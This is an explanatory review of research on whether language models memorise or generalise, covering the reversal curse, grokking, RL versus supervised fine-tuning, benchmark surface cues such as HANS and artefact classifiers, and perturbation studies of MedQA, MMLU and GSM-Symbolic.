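The paper supports its account with a theorem. If the loss on any example lies between 0 and B, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

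test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√[ln(1/δ) / 2n]

Here n is the number of training examples, and Δ measures how much the distribution of test questions differs from that of training questions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. The formula gives an upper bound on the loss, so a large Δ allows for failure but doesn't imply it. When every test question uses a pair of operations absent from training, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, but the loss can't exceed B anyway. The theorem therefore doesn't limit the loss any further in the cases where the models failed most clearly. The evidence for the paper's claim that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" has to come from the experiments.

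Some of those experiments suggest that the problem is narrow training. A model quickly learned to handle a new pair of operations when about 1.5 in every 10,000 of its fine-tuning examples used that pair. So few examples can't contain the answers for all the other strings, so the model must have reused much of what it had already learned. Training on text of varied lengths also improved accuracy on new lengths. Zhao and colleagues regard this kind of fine-tuning as a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar problems. That description fits a model that needs a new patch for every pair, but a model trained on 20 operations and many of their combinations might need far fewer patches.

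### Memorising puzzles and learning to solve them

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, found that memorisation and reasoning can increase together, although people often treat evidence of one as evidence against the other. The study used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says, "Ben is a knave," and Ben says, "We are both knights." Ben can't be telling the truth, because then Ann would be a knight and her statement would be false. So Ben is a knave and Ann is a knight. If Ben instead says, "At least one of us is a knave," then Ben is a knight and Ann is a knave.

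The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on 1,000 puzzles of each size from three to eight people and tested them on 100 new puzzles of each size. The training data included worked solutions in some runs and only the answers in others. They also used a program to make slightly altered versions of each puzzle, some with new names or reordered statements and others with a changed statement that gave a different answer.

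Their memorisation score is the share of all puzzles that a model solves in the original form but not consistently after a change:

score = (number solved − number solved consistently) / total

If a model solves 95 of 100 training puzzles and still solves only 45 of those 95 after the change, the score is 0.50. The researchers found scores of about 0.50 on the eight-person training puzzles. Such a score doesn't prove memorisation by itself, because some right answers turn wrong by chance. Scores were generally higher on training puzzles than on new ones, which is stronger evidence. Changes to the logic also hurt performance more than changes to the wording.

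Yet the same models became better at puzzles they had never seen. Training on puzzles of one size generally improved accuracy on other sizes. GPT-4o-mini initially solved almost no eight-person puzzles. After training on 10,000 of them, with answers but no worked solutions, it solved 52% of new ones. Guessing would succeed about 0.4% of the time, because there are 256 ways to label eight people. The model also could not have memorised the test puzzles, because there are about 10²⁴ puzzles of that size.

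During training, LLaMA3-8B's memorisation score rose even as its solutions became more consistent. This is possible because the score also depends on how many puzzles the model solves. For example, if the model solves 40% of the training puzzles and fails on 80% of those when they are changed, its score is 0.32. If it later solves 95% and fails on half of those when they are changed, its score is 0.475. The model has memorised more puzzles, but it can also solve more of them after they are changed.

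In another experiment, the researchers trained LLaMA3-8B on puzzles where each answer was wrong about at least one person. The model still improved on new puzzles, perhaps because most of the answers were partly right. GPT-4o-mini didn't improve when every answer was wrong, but it could improve when no more than half were.

Xie and colleagues leave open whether the models learned general rules or shortcuts that solve only some puzzles. The results for puzzles of other sizes are evidence against a shortcut that works at only one size. A stricter test would generate the new puzzles by a different method, as Zhang and colleagues did.

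### Grokking

If memorisation and general ability can develop at different speeds, the result of a test may depend on when training stops. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described an extreme case in *Grokking*. They trained small networks on tables of mathematical operations such as clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2, and left out some entries. The networks could fit the training entries while still scoring at chance on the missing ones, but with much longer training, some reached perfect accuracy on those too. This took longer when the training set was smaller.

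A researcher who stopped training when training accuracy reached 100% would have concluded that the network could only memorise. It had only memorised at that point, but with more training on the same data it could learn to generalise.

It is less clear how often this happens elsewhere. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute the delay to the overall size of a network's weights. A network can easily fit the training data with large weights, but it predicts new examples well only when its weights are in a narrower range. A network that starts with large weights may therefore memorise first and improve on new examples only as its weights slowly shrink. Using this idea, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from the arithmetic tasks where it first appeared. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also found grokking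 in linear regression, a basic statistical method, and could induce it by adding irrelevant information to the inputs.

Grokking therefore also occurs outside neural networks and isn't an inevitable stage of training, and more training won't always replace a cue with the core rule. In the grokking experiments, the missing entries follow the same rule as the others and no simple cue predicts them. But the wrong rule fits the training data perfectly in Zhao and colleagues' puzzles, so nothing in the data would lead a model to abandon it.

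### Imitation and reinforcement learning

All the training so far was by imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce the answers or solutions that it is shown. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), by Tianzhe Chu and colleagues, compared this with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own attempts. ("SFT" stands for supervised fine-tuning, which is training by imitation.)

One task was a card game in which the player combines four cards to reach 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With a king, a 7, a 5 and a 2, the training rule allows 10 + 7 + 5 + 2 = 24. Under the test rule that sum is 27, so the player needs another solution, such as 2 × 13 − 7 + 5. A model that has learned that a king is worth 10 will fail, while one that takes the value from the stated rule can adapt.

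Chu and colleagues found that gains from reinforcement learning carried over to the new rules, both in this game and in a navigation task, whereas imitation tended to produce memorisation. The same was true when they changed what the cards or scenes looked like. But they found it necessary to train the models by imitation first, to make the format of their answers stable enough for reinforcement learning to work.

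The reason for reinforcement learning's advantage isn't obvious, since a model that always treats a king as 10 earns full reward in training under either method. Imitation may push the model to reproduce each line of a solution, including the 10, while reinforcement learning may strengthen methods the model already uses, possibly including reading the rules. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) instead looks for the explanation in the training data and proposes filtering the examples used for imitation to narrow the gap. It also notes that imitating a stronger model's outputs sometimes matches or beats reinforcement learning.

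Later experiments tested whether reinforcement learning helps models combine skills, which Zhao and colleagues' models had failed to do. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used a similar string task but with 24 basic functions instead of two. The models were first trained on worked solutions. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the correct final string then substantially improved their accuracy on new combinations. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to handle more numbers than in training and solutions with an unfamiliar structure, but remained weak on expressions nested on the right, such as a − (b ÷ (c + d)).

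Two studies of more demanding tasks differ on whether models can combine skills they learned separately. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model learned to write programs that simulate objects bouncing inside boxes. It had practised with rotating boxes and moving boxes separately, and after reinforcement learning it solved 60–70% of problems that combined such features, compared with almost none before. In *OMEGA* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model often scored above 69% on individual mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but the gains didn't reliably carry over to problems that needed two skills together. *RL Grokking Recipe* suggests that the tasks explain the difference, because a programmer can often join two pieces of code, whereas combining mathematical skills may take a new idea. Both studies found accuracy near zero on problems that needed a new kind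 of solution.

### Learning "A is B" without "B is A"

Facts are a particularly simple test because reversing a statement requires no calculation. Anyone who learns that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* can say who directed *A Journey Through Time*. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models often can't answer questions reversed in this way.

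Barrington and the film are both invented. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) reports that GPT-4 made up names and descriptions, which the researchers paired at random so that no earlier training could have included the facts. The training sentences always put the name first for some of the fictitious celebrities and the description first for others, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne". When the researchers fine-tuned a model on these sentences and tested it in the opposite direction, the right name was no more probable than a random one.

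This follows fairly directly from how most language models are trained. When the training text gives Barrington's name first, training makes the description more probable after the name. It doesn't train the model to predict the name from the description, even though the fact is the same in either order.

Changing the training can therefore change the result. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model that learns by filling in gaps in a text. When given a name and asked for the description, the reverse of the training order, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. A modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and similar phrases intact, which greatly improved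 performance on reversed questions. The researchers also argue that more ordinary text won't solve the problem, because most facts are rare and may appear in only one direction even in trillions of words.

### Facts that a model stores but doesn't retrieve

A model that can't name the director of *A Journey Through Time* may lack the fact in that direction, or it may have stored the fact but be unable to retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, most of them at Google Research, tried to separate these possibilities. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with a method they call knowledge profiling. They couldn't inspect every model's training data, so they used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which was almost certainly included in it.

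To find out whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the fact appears and asked it to continue the passage or answer a question about what came next. They counted the fact as "encoded" if more than half the model's graded responses to either task were correct, and as "known" only if the model passed the same threshold on each of four questions, two in the direction of the original text and two in reverse. For example, if the fact is that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, the direct question is where Oasis first played, and the reverse question is which famous band first played at the Boardwalk.

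The strongest models had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without writing out any reasoning, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. Part of that gap comes from the definitions, since a fact needs one success to count as encoded and four to count as known. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question would pass all four only 66% of the time. But the researchers also found differences that the definitions can't explain. When asked directly, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, but when asked in reverse, it recalled 74%. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages, almost as many as the 99.5% from the most-visited. It recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most-visited.

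When the models chose from four possible answers, the reverse direction was no harder than the direct one, and for nine models it was easier. This suggests the models had stored a connection that worked in both directions. The evidence is indirect, because a model can also find the right option by ruling out the others.

When the reasoning models could reason before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they had otherwise missed, but at most 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Reasoning also cut GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2. Calderon and colleagues compare this to recalling, with some effort, a name on the tip of one's tongue. On this reading, many of these errors are failures of performance rather than competence.

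The direction of the question affected these models' answers, but its phrasing had no noticeable effect, at least for simple facts. In 104 statistical comparisons, the researchers found no significant difference between questions that kept close to Wikipedia's wording and questions phrased more naturally.

### From small models to large ones

A small experiment can refute a general claim. Zhang and colleagues' results show that near-perfect accuracy on held-out questions doesn't prove that a model has learned the core rule. A model that has memorised its training questions may still have learned something general, as Xie and colleagues' results show. Both points apply to models of any size, because they concern what can be inferred from a test score.

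The size of these effects may not carry over to commercial models. The model that scored 0.01% on a new pair of operations had trained on only three pairs, while commercial models train on text in which operations, lengths and formats vary widely. Zhao and colleagues obtained similar results with models of 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, which shows that increasing model size alone doesn't make up for narrow data, but they didn't vary the breadth of the data nearly as much. They acknowledge that letter puzzles leave out much of the richness of natural language and that they can't measure how far a test question differs from a commercial model's training data.

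Their results for LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B show what intensive drilling does to a large model, but not how the model would have handled an unfamiliar task before the drilling. Fine-tuning ran for 24,000 training steps of 128 examples each, about 3 million examples in total. A model that has just practised two-step puzzles 3 million times may well write two steps when it needs one. The researchers couldn't learn how it would have done before the drilling by testing it then, because it hadn't yet learned the puzzle notation and its answers were random.

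Calderon and colleagues studied leading models and natural facts, but they had to infer what the models had trained on, and they tested the recall of single facts rather than reasoning. The reversal curse is the best case for generalising from small experiments, because researchers first isolated it with invented celebrities and it reappeared, in a much milder form, in GPT-5. For reasoning, the artificial tasks show that training can produce a model that relies on cues and scores almost perfectly. To find out whether cues also raise the scores of commercial models, researchers have to measure how many benchmark questions a program can answer from the cues alone.

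## Benchmarks that can be answered from surface cues

Researchers can test whether a language model relies on a surface cue in two steps. They first train a simple program that is given only the cue. If it scores well above chance, the cue is enough for a good score on that benchmark. They then check whether the language model uses the cue, for example by changing the right answer while leaving the cue in place.

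A program that looked only for the word "left" scored 95% on the stories about Maya's candles. This shows that the word is usually enough to get the right answer, but another program with a high score may have kept track of the candles instead.

### Classifiers that saw half of each question

The best-known examples come from natural language inference. In this task, a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis certainly true (entailment), certainly false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Doing this properly requires reading both sentences. Researchers built two large collections of such pairs, SNLI and MultiNLI (MNLI), by showing online workers a premise and asking them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

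Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a basic text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of the SNLI test pairs and about 53% of the MNLI pairs correctly, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

The classifier relied on patterns in how the workers wrote, which the researchers call annotation artefacts. One premise described a woman selling bamboo sticks. For the contradiction, the worker wrote that she was not taking money for them, and for the neutral hypothesis, that she was selling them to help provide for her family. Workers can quickly contradict a sentence by adding "not", or write something that may or may not be true by adding a purpose. Words such as "nobody" and "no" therefore predicted contradiction. So did "cat", probably because many of the pictures described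 in the premises showed dogs.

Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test pairs into easy ones, which their classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93% on the easy SNLI pairs and 73% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts. The gap is consistent with that, but pairs without a telltale word may also be harder to judge. The full models must also have used more than the classifier's cues, because a model that used only those would have got every hard pair wrong.

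In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested more directly whether models rely on surface cues. They chose premise-hypothesis pairs that a simple program could label from such cues, then kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that a different label was right. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts the original premise, in which she walks the ox through a green field, but follows from the new one, in which the ox carries her through the Sahara.

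On 300 edited SNLI pairs, RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, averaged 73%, compared with 91% on the ordinary test. A model that used only words and short phrases scored 16%. RoBERTa was therefore using the premise most of the time, although it scored only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger compare the situation to that of a person who learns a task from examples that contain giveaways. If half of each question is hidden, she has to use the giveaways, but she may do the task properly when she can see the whole question.

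Their study covered one model and two datasets. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated the idea in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* and applied it to 15 models and ten datasets. They replaced one part of a question with the same part of another question chosen at random. For example, "The other men were shuffled around" might now follow "The dog barked", so the right answer becomes "neutral" (neither implied nor contradicted). Whether models kept their old answer depended mainly on the dataset. Adding more worked examples to GPT-3's prompt raised its accuracy but made it respond less to these replacements, so a model can become more accurate while relying less on the whole question.

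Deleting the premise altogether is a poorer test because, as Elazar and colleagues point out, a model trained on pairs may behave unpredictably when given half of one. In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020), BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet fell to about 35% on MNLI without premises. The study interpreted this as a sign that they weren't exploiting artefacts, but the result doesn't show how they handle complete pairs.

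### HANS and the word-overlap cue

The first pair below has the label "entailment", and the second doesn't:

- "The judge was paid by the actor." → "The actor paid the judge."
- "The actor was paid by the judge." → "The actor paid the judge."

In the first pair, the actor pays in both sentences. In the second, the judge pays in the premise and the actor pays in the hypothesis. Yet the two premises contain the same words, and each contains every word of the hypothesis. A program that answers "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis will get the first pair right and the second wrong.

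In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models judge a hypothesis to follow from a premise whenever the premise contains all of its words. In the MNLI training data, this cue was right for 2,158 of the pairs it applied to and wrong for 261, an accuracy of 89%. They built a test called HANS, with 30,000 pairs, on which this cue and two narrower versions of it are right half the time.

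BERT scored 84% on MNLI. On HANS, BERT and three older models were nearly always right on the pairs that fitted the cues, but they mostly scored below 10% on the others, where guessing would score 50%. BERT scored zero on pairs that only swapped two people, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". A score this far below chance is much better evidence that a model relies on a cue than a score of 50% would be, because a model could score 50% just by guessing.

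McCoy and colleagues also tested people on HANS to check whether it was unfair. Online workers averaged 76%, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, so HANS is harder for people too. But the workers did about equally well whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

The failure came largely from the training data. Adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs, about 8% of the size of the MNLI training set, made BERT do very well on HANS. Its MNLI score barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%, so the ordinary test could not distinguish a BERT that failed on swapped sentences from one that handled them. But in one experiment, the added data included many passive sentences that did not entail the hypothesis and none that did. BERT then scored zero on passive sentences that did entail it, probably because it had learned to treat a passive premise as a sign of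 non-entailment.

### Predicting the answers to newer benchmarks

BERT and RoBERTa learned inference from the benchmark's own training pairs, which contained artefacts. Most people now use language models without this kind of training, and newer benchmarks may have fewer artefacts. *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues, 2024) examined whether 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, on subjects including law, moral judgement and spatial reasoning, contain artefacts, and whether language models rely on them without being trained on the benchmark. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

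For each benchmark, they trained simple classifiers on features such as how often each word or pair of neighbouring words appeared, without any information about what the question meant. They measured success by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (accuracy − accuracy expected by chance) / (1 − accuracy expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. On a test with two equally common answers, an accuracy of 60% gives a kappa of 0.2, and 80% gives 0.6. The classifiers exceeded 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks and 0.6 on a few, including one about corporate lobbying and one about spatial inference. Surface cues therefore help only slightly on some of the nine, but a program could largely answer others without the ability they are supposed to measure.

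To test whether language models used these cues, Pacchiardi and colleagues collected results for 44 models, though not every model on every benchmark. They compared each model's accuracy on questions the classifier got right with its accuracy on the rest. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer tended to do better on the questions the classifier got right. After correction for the number of comparisons, the p-values were between 0.05 and 0.1, which is weak evidence by the usual standard. There was little or no evidence of a difference for models from several other companies, including Google and Cohere.

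This comparison has the same weakness as the division into easy and hard pairs, since predictable questions may simply be easier. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge this, call their evidence inconclusive and say that settling the matter would take experiments that alter the questions. A model that shows no difference might still be using cues that their classifiers couldn't detect.

### Inference questions without nouns

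Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, ran such an experiment on eight language models. They deleted every noun from the questions, so that "The judge was paid by the actor" would become "The was paid by the". People find many of the resulting questions difficult or impossible. The researchers compared MNLI with ANLI, whose writers had to produce hypotheses that fooled strong models, which left fewer simple cues. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

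share kept = (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (accuracy with nouns − chance)

The accuracy of a version of RoBERTa trained on MNLI fell from 87.8% to 72.8%. Chance is 33.3%, so the model kept 39.5 of its 54.5 percentage points above chance, or 72%.

| Model | MNLI, intact | MNLI, no nouns | Share kept, MNLI | ANLI, intact | Share kept, ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 88% | 73% | 72% | 56% | 24% |
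| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 63% | 63% | 75% | 29% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89% | 70% | 70% | 62% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 89% | 69% | 68% | 51% | 14% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67% | 35% | 47% | 56% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 53% | 56% | 71% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74% | 42% | 49% | 58% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 81% | 50% | 36% | 64% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 | 72% | 50% | 43% | 78% | 38% |

For six of the language models, the shares include a correction, so they don't follow directly from the accuracies. With the nouns removed from the MNLI questions, Muse Glimmer gave the same answer to 96% of them, and its accuracy fell almost to chance. But the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers still varied between questions in a useful way. The researchers therefore subtracted each answer's average score from its score on each question, then picked the highest. They couldn't do this for Mistral Large 3 or Grok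 4.7, which didn't provide scores.

Every model that answered directly kept a much larger share on MNLI than on ANLI. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept similar shares on both, but the researchers tested it on only 400 questions per task.

The evidence suggests that memorisation of MNLI, which is older and widely copied, does not explain the result. In the published training data of an earlier OLMo model, the researchers found text from 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round but from only 21% of those in MNLI. Questions whose premises appeared in that data were no more robust than the others.

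For a more direct test, the researchers built new questions from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, 168 in the style of MNLI and 148 under instructions to avoid its best-known cues, and volunteers checked the labels. When the researchers removed the nouns, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style questions (50–75%) than on those written to avoid cues (37–57%). When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "not", the order reversed in all seven models they tested. Memorisation can't explain this pattern, because the questions were new. However, the new set is small, and most questions had only one human checker.

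The third benchmark, BioASQ, has yes/no questions about biomedicine with passages of evidence. The researchers deleted the nouns from the passages but left the questions intact. They measured how often each of five models gave a higher "yes" score to a question whose answer was yes than to one whose answer was no. Without the nouns, the models kept 88–98% of their above-chance performance, compared with 55–79% on MNLI by the same measure. Without the passages, they kept 64–89% on BioASQ. A classifier that saw only the questions did no better than always giving the more common answer, so the models probably relied on biomedical facts learned in training rather than on simple cues in the wording.

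Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that a benchmark score neither confirms nor refutes understanding. A high MNLI score can't confirm it, because a program can get much of that score from cues. But the cues don't refute it either, since all eight models scored between 93% and 98% on the cue-free questions with their nouns in place, which gave them nothing obvious to exploit. On BioASQ, a model might also know the answer without having understood the passage. The researchers regard understanding as a matter of degree and think experiments of this kind are most useful for finding out what a benchmark can distinguish.

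Their results also show why the two parts of the test need to stay separate. A model that answers correctly without nouns must be using whatever remains, but it may still use the nouns when they are present, like the person in Srikanth and Rudinger's comparison.

### Medical questions without the familiar answer

A tester can also leave the question alone and change the options. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues sampled 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option in each, such as "Reassurance", with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked each new version, and the researchers kept the 68 questions for which "none" was now the right answer. They tested six models and prompted each to write out its reasoning.

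| Model | Original | With "none of the other answers" | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 points |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 points |

All six drops were statistically significant, but their sizes are uncertain because the test had only 68 questions. DeepSeek-R1's drop could plausibly be from 3 to 19 points. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that really reasoned would do equally well on both versions, because the medicine is the same. They interpret the drops as a sign of pattern matching.

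One objection is that the new form of question may be harder in itself. In an ordinary multiple-choice question, a student can choose the option that looks best, even if she isn't sure it's right. When the right answer is "none", she has to be confident enough to reject every other option. If there are three of them and she has an independent 90% chance of rejecting each, she will reject all three only 73% of the time. The problem is worse in medical questions, because a treatment can be reasonable without being the best choice, and it may look like the intended answer once the best choice is removed.

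The study had no human test-takers, so it can't show how much harder the new version is. The failures on HANS were so persuasive because of McCoy and colleagues' results with human test-takers. Another useful control would be to replace a wrong option with "none" and keep the correct one. If accuracy stayed high, the mere presence of an unusual option could not explain the drops the study found.

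Models may also avoid "none" because it is rarely the right answer in the exams they have seen. They would then be relying on an inessential feature, but one that comes from how people write exams and has little to do with the models' medical knowledge. The two reasoning models' scores fell least, possibly because they rely less on familiar answers or are better at ruling out options one by one. The study shows that high MedQA scores don't carry over to this format, but it doesn't establish brittleness, meaning a drop in scores on questions that are no harder.

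### An audit of MMLU

MMLU is a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) tested whether MMLU scores depend on familiar wording. They took 100 questions, about 17 from each of six subjects, and had GPT-4o write two variants of every question. One was a paraphrase, and the other replaced the names of key people or things with indirect descriptions, as if "Shakespeare" became "the author of *Hamlet*".

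Across six models, average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. Qwen3-235B fell from 83.3% on the originals to 68.8% on the indirect versions, and Llama 3.3 70B from 77.1% to 62.5%. GPT-4o, which wrote the variants, scored 58.8% on the originals, 67.7% on the paraphrases and 59.4% on the indirect versions. A model may score higher on questions in its own phrasing, so using GPT-4o to write the variants could have affected the comparison.

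Reddy M and Karmakar report no human check of the variants, so some may be ambiguous or have a different right answer from the original. The indirect versions also require the model to work out who or what the description refers to before it can answer. The paraphrases are the fairer test of familiarity with the wording, and scores on them fell by an average of 5 points.

Other figures are hard to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29.2% on the original questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The researchers attribute this to an unusual kind of memorisation, but an error in collecting the model's answers would be a simpler explanation. The average drop on indirect questions is 7.0 points in the results by model but 11.5 in the results by subject, although both should be based on the same answers.

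The researchers link the drops in accuracy to contamination. In a separate sample of 513 MMLU questions, they found 13.8% on the web with their answers. Accuracy on indirect questions fell most in law and ethics, by 19.8 points each, and they describe both areas as heavily contaminated. But their evidence for ethics comes mostly from philosophy questions, and the humanities as a whole had the lowest contamination rate. Accuracy in mathematics fell by only 5 points, even though science and mathematics had the highest rate.

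They also report signs of memorisation for 72.5% of the questions, counting a question if a model could restore one missing word or roughly reconstruct a missing wrong option. But a model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran a similar test on pairs of sentences, the model restored 43–70% of the missing words, but only 23–35% when the word didn't appear elsewhere in the question. A more direct check for memorisation is to have people write new questions of the same kind and difficulty, as was done for school mathematics in GSM1k.

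## Mathematics questions with changed names, numbers or wording

School mathematics questions are easy to vary because a program can change the numbers and calculate the new answer while the method stays the same. Researchers have also scrambled the text, changed questions so that the old method no longer works, and had people write new questions of the same difficulty. Much of the dispute over the results is about which drops in accuracy are larger than chance would explain and which variants are harder than they look.

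### Questions turned into templates

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 test questions from GSM8K into templates. A template for Maya's question would read "[Name] packs x boxes with y [things] in each. She sells z of them at a market. How many does she have left?", with the answer x × y − z. It would also set a range for each number and conditions such as z ≤ x × y. A program then fills the gaps. If it draws "Priya", "soaps", 7, 14 and 39, the new answer is 98 − 39 = 59.

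The researchers, most of whom worked at Apple, drew 50 variants from each template. This gave them 50 tests of 100 questions, and each test had one variant of every original. They checked ten variants per template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models got right. They tested 25 models, none newer than 2024. They gave each model eight worked examples, and the model wrote out its own steps. For all but OpenAI's two o1 models, the researchers always took the most probable next word, so asking the same question twice should give the same answer.

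Scores varied from one set of variants to the next. Gemma2-9B, a small model from Google, scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, and the gap for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini was about 15 points. Most models also scored higher on the original questions than on the average set of variants. Average scores stayed close to those on the originals when only the names changed, but changing the numbers lowered the averages and made scores vary more.

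In further versions, the researchers added clauses that change the answer. In one question, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. An added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which reduces the total to $24. A second added clause gives a 25% discount on bills over $10, which reduces it to $18.

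The last version, GSM-NoOp (short for "no operation"), adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. In another, a shopper buys school supplies at today's prices, and the question mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. OpenAI's o1-preview took off the 10% and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

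| Model (2024) | Original | New names and numbers | One more clause | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0% | 88.3% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 53.8% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
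| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models weren't capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to reproduce steps from their training data. Some columns of the table support this better than others. Questions with more clauses are harder, so lower scores on them don't show brittleness. New names and numbers had almost no effect on GPT-4o and a modest effect on most of the smaller models. The irrelevant clause lowered scores by far the most, even though it adds no step to the solution.

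More examples in the prompt didn't fix this problem. In one experiment, all eight worked examples were variants of the test question without the irrelevant clause. They showed the right steps, but most models did no better. In another, the examples came from other GSM-NoOp questions and showed that the extra clause should be ignored. Llama3-8B's score stayed the same and Phi-3's fell slightly.

The study reports no results from people, so it can't show how often the extra clause would mislead a schoolchild. Textbook questions rarely include irrelevant numbers, and some of the clauses are hard to interpret. One question is how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60, but a careful reader might wonder whether the question is about the food left after the donation. Both o1 models answered $39, which is the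 difference in cost for the remaining food. The kiwi question is less ambiguous, because no ordinary reading excludes the small kiwis from the count.

### Whether new numbers lower scores by more than chance

The study drew wide attention, including criticism of its statistics. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argued that chance would produce most of the variation between tests. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each question, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points, so any score from 72% to 88% (two standard deviations either side of 80%) is unremarkable. Scores vary because the program draws names and numbers at random, and some sums are harder than others. The actual scores tended to vary slightly less than this calculation allows.

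They then compared each model's score on the originals with its average on the variants. At the usual 5% significance level, three of the 25 models (Gemma-7b, Phi-2 and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1) did worse on the variants, and Llama3-8b did better. For the other 21, the difference could be due to chance.

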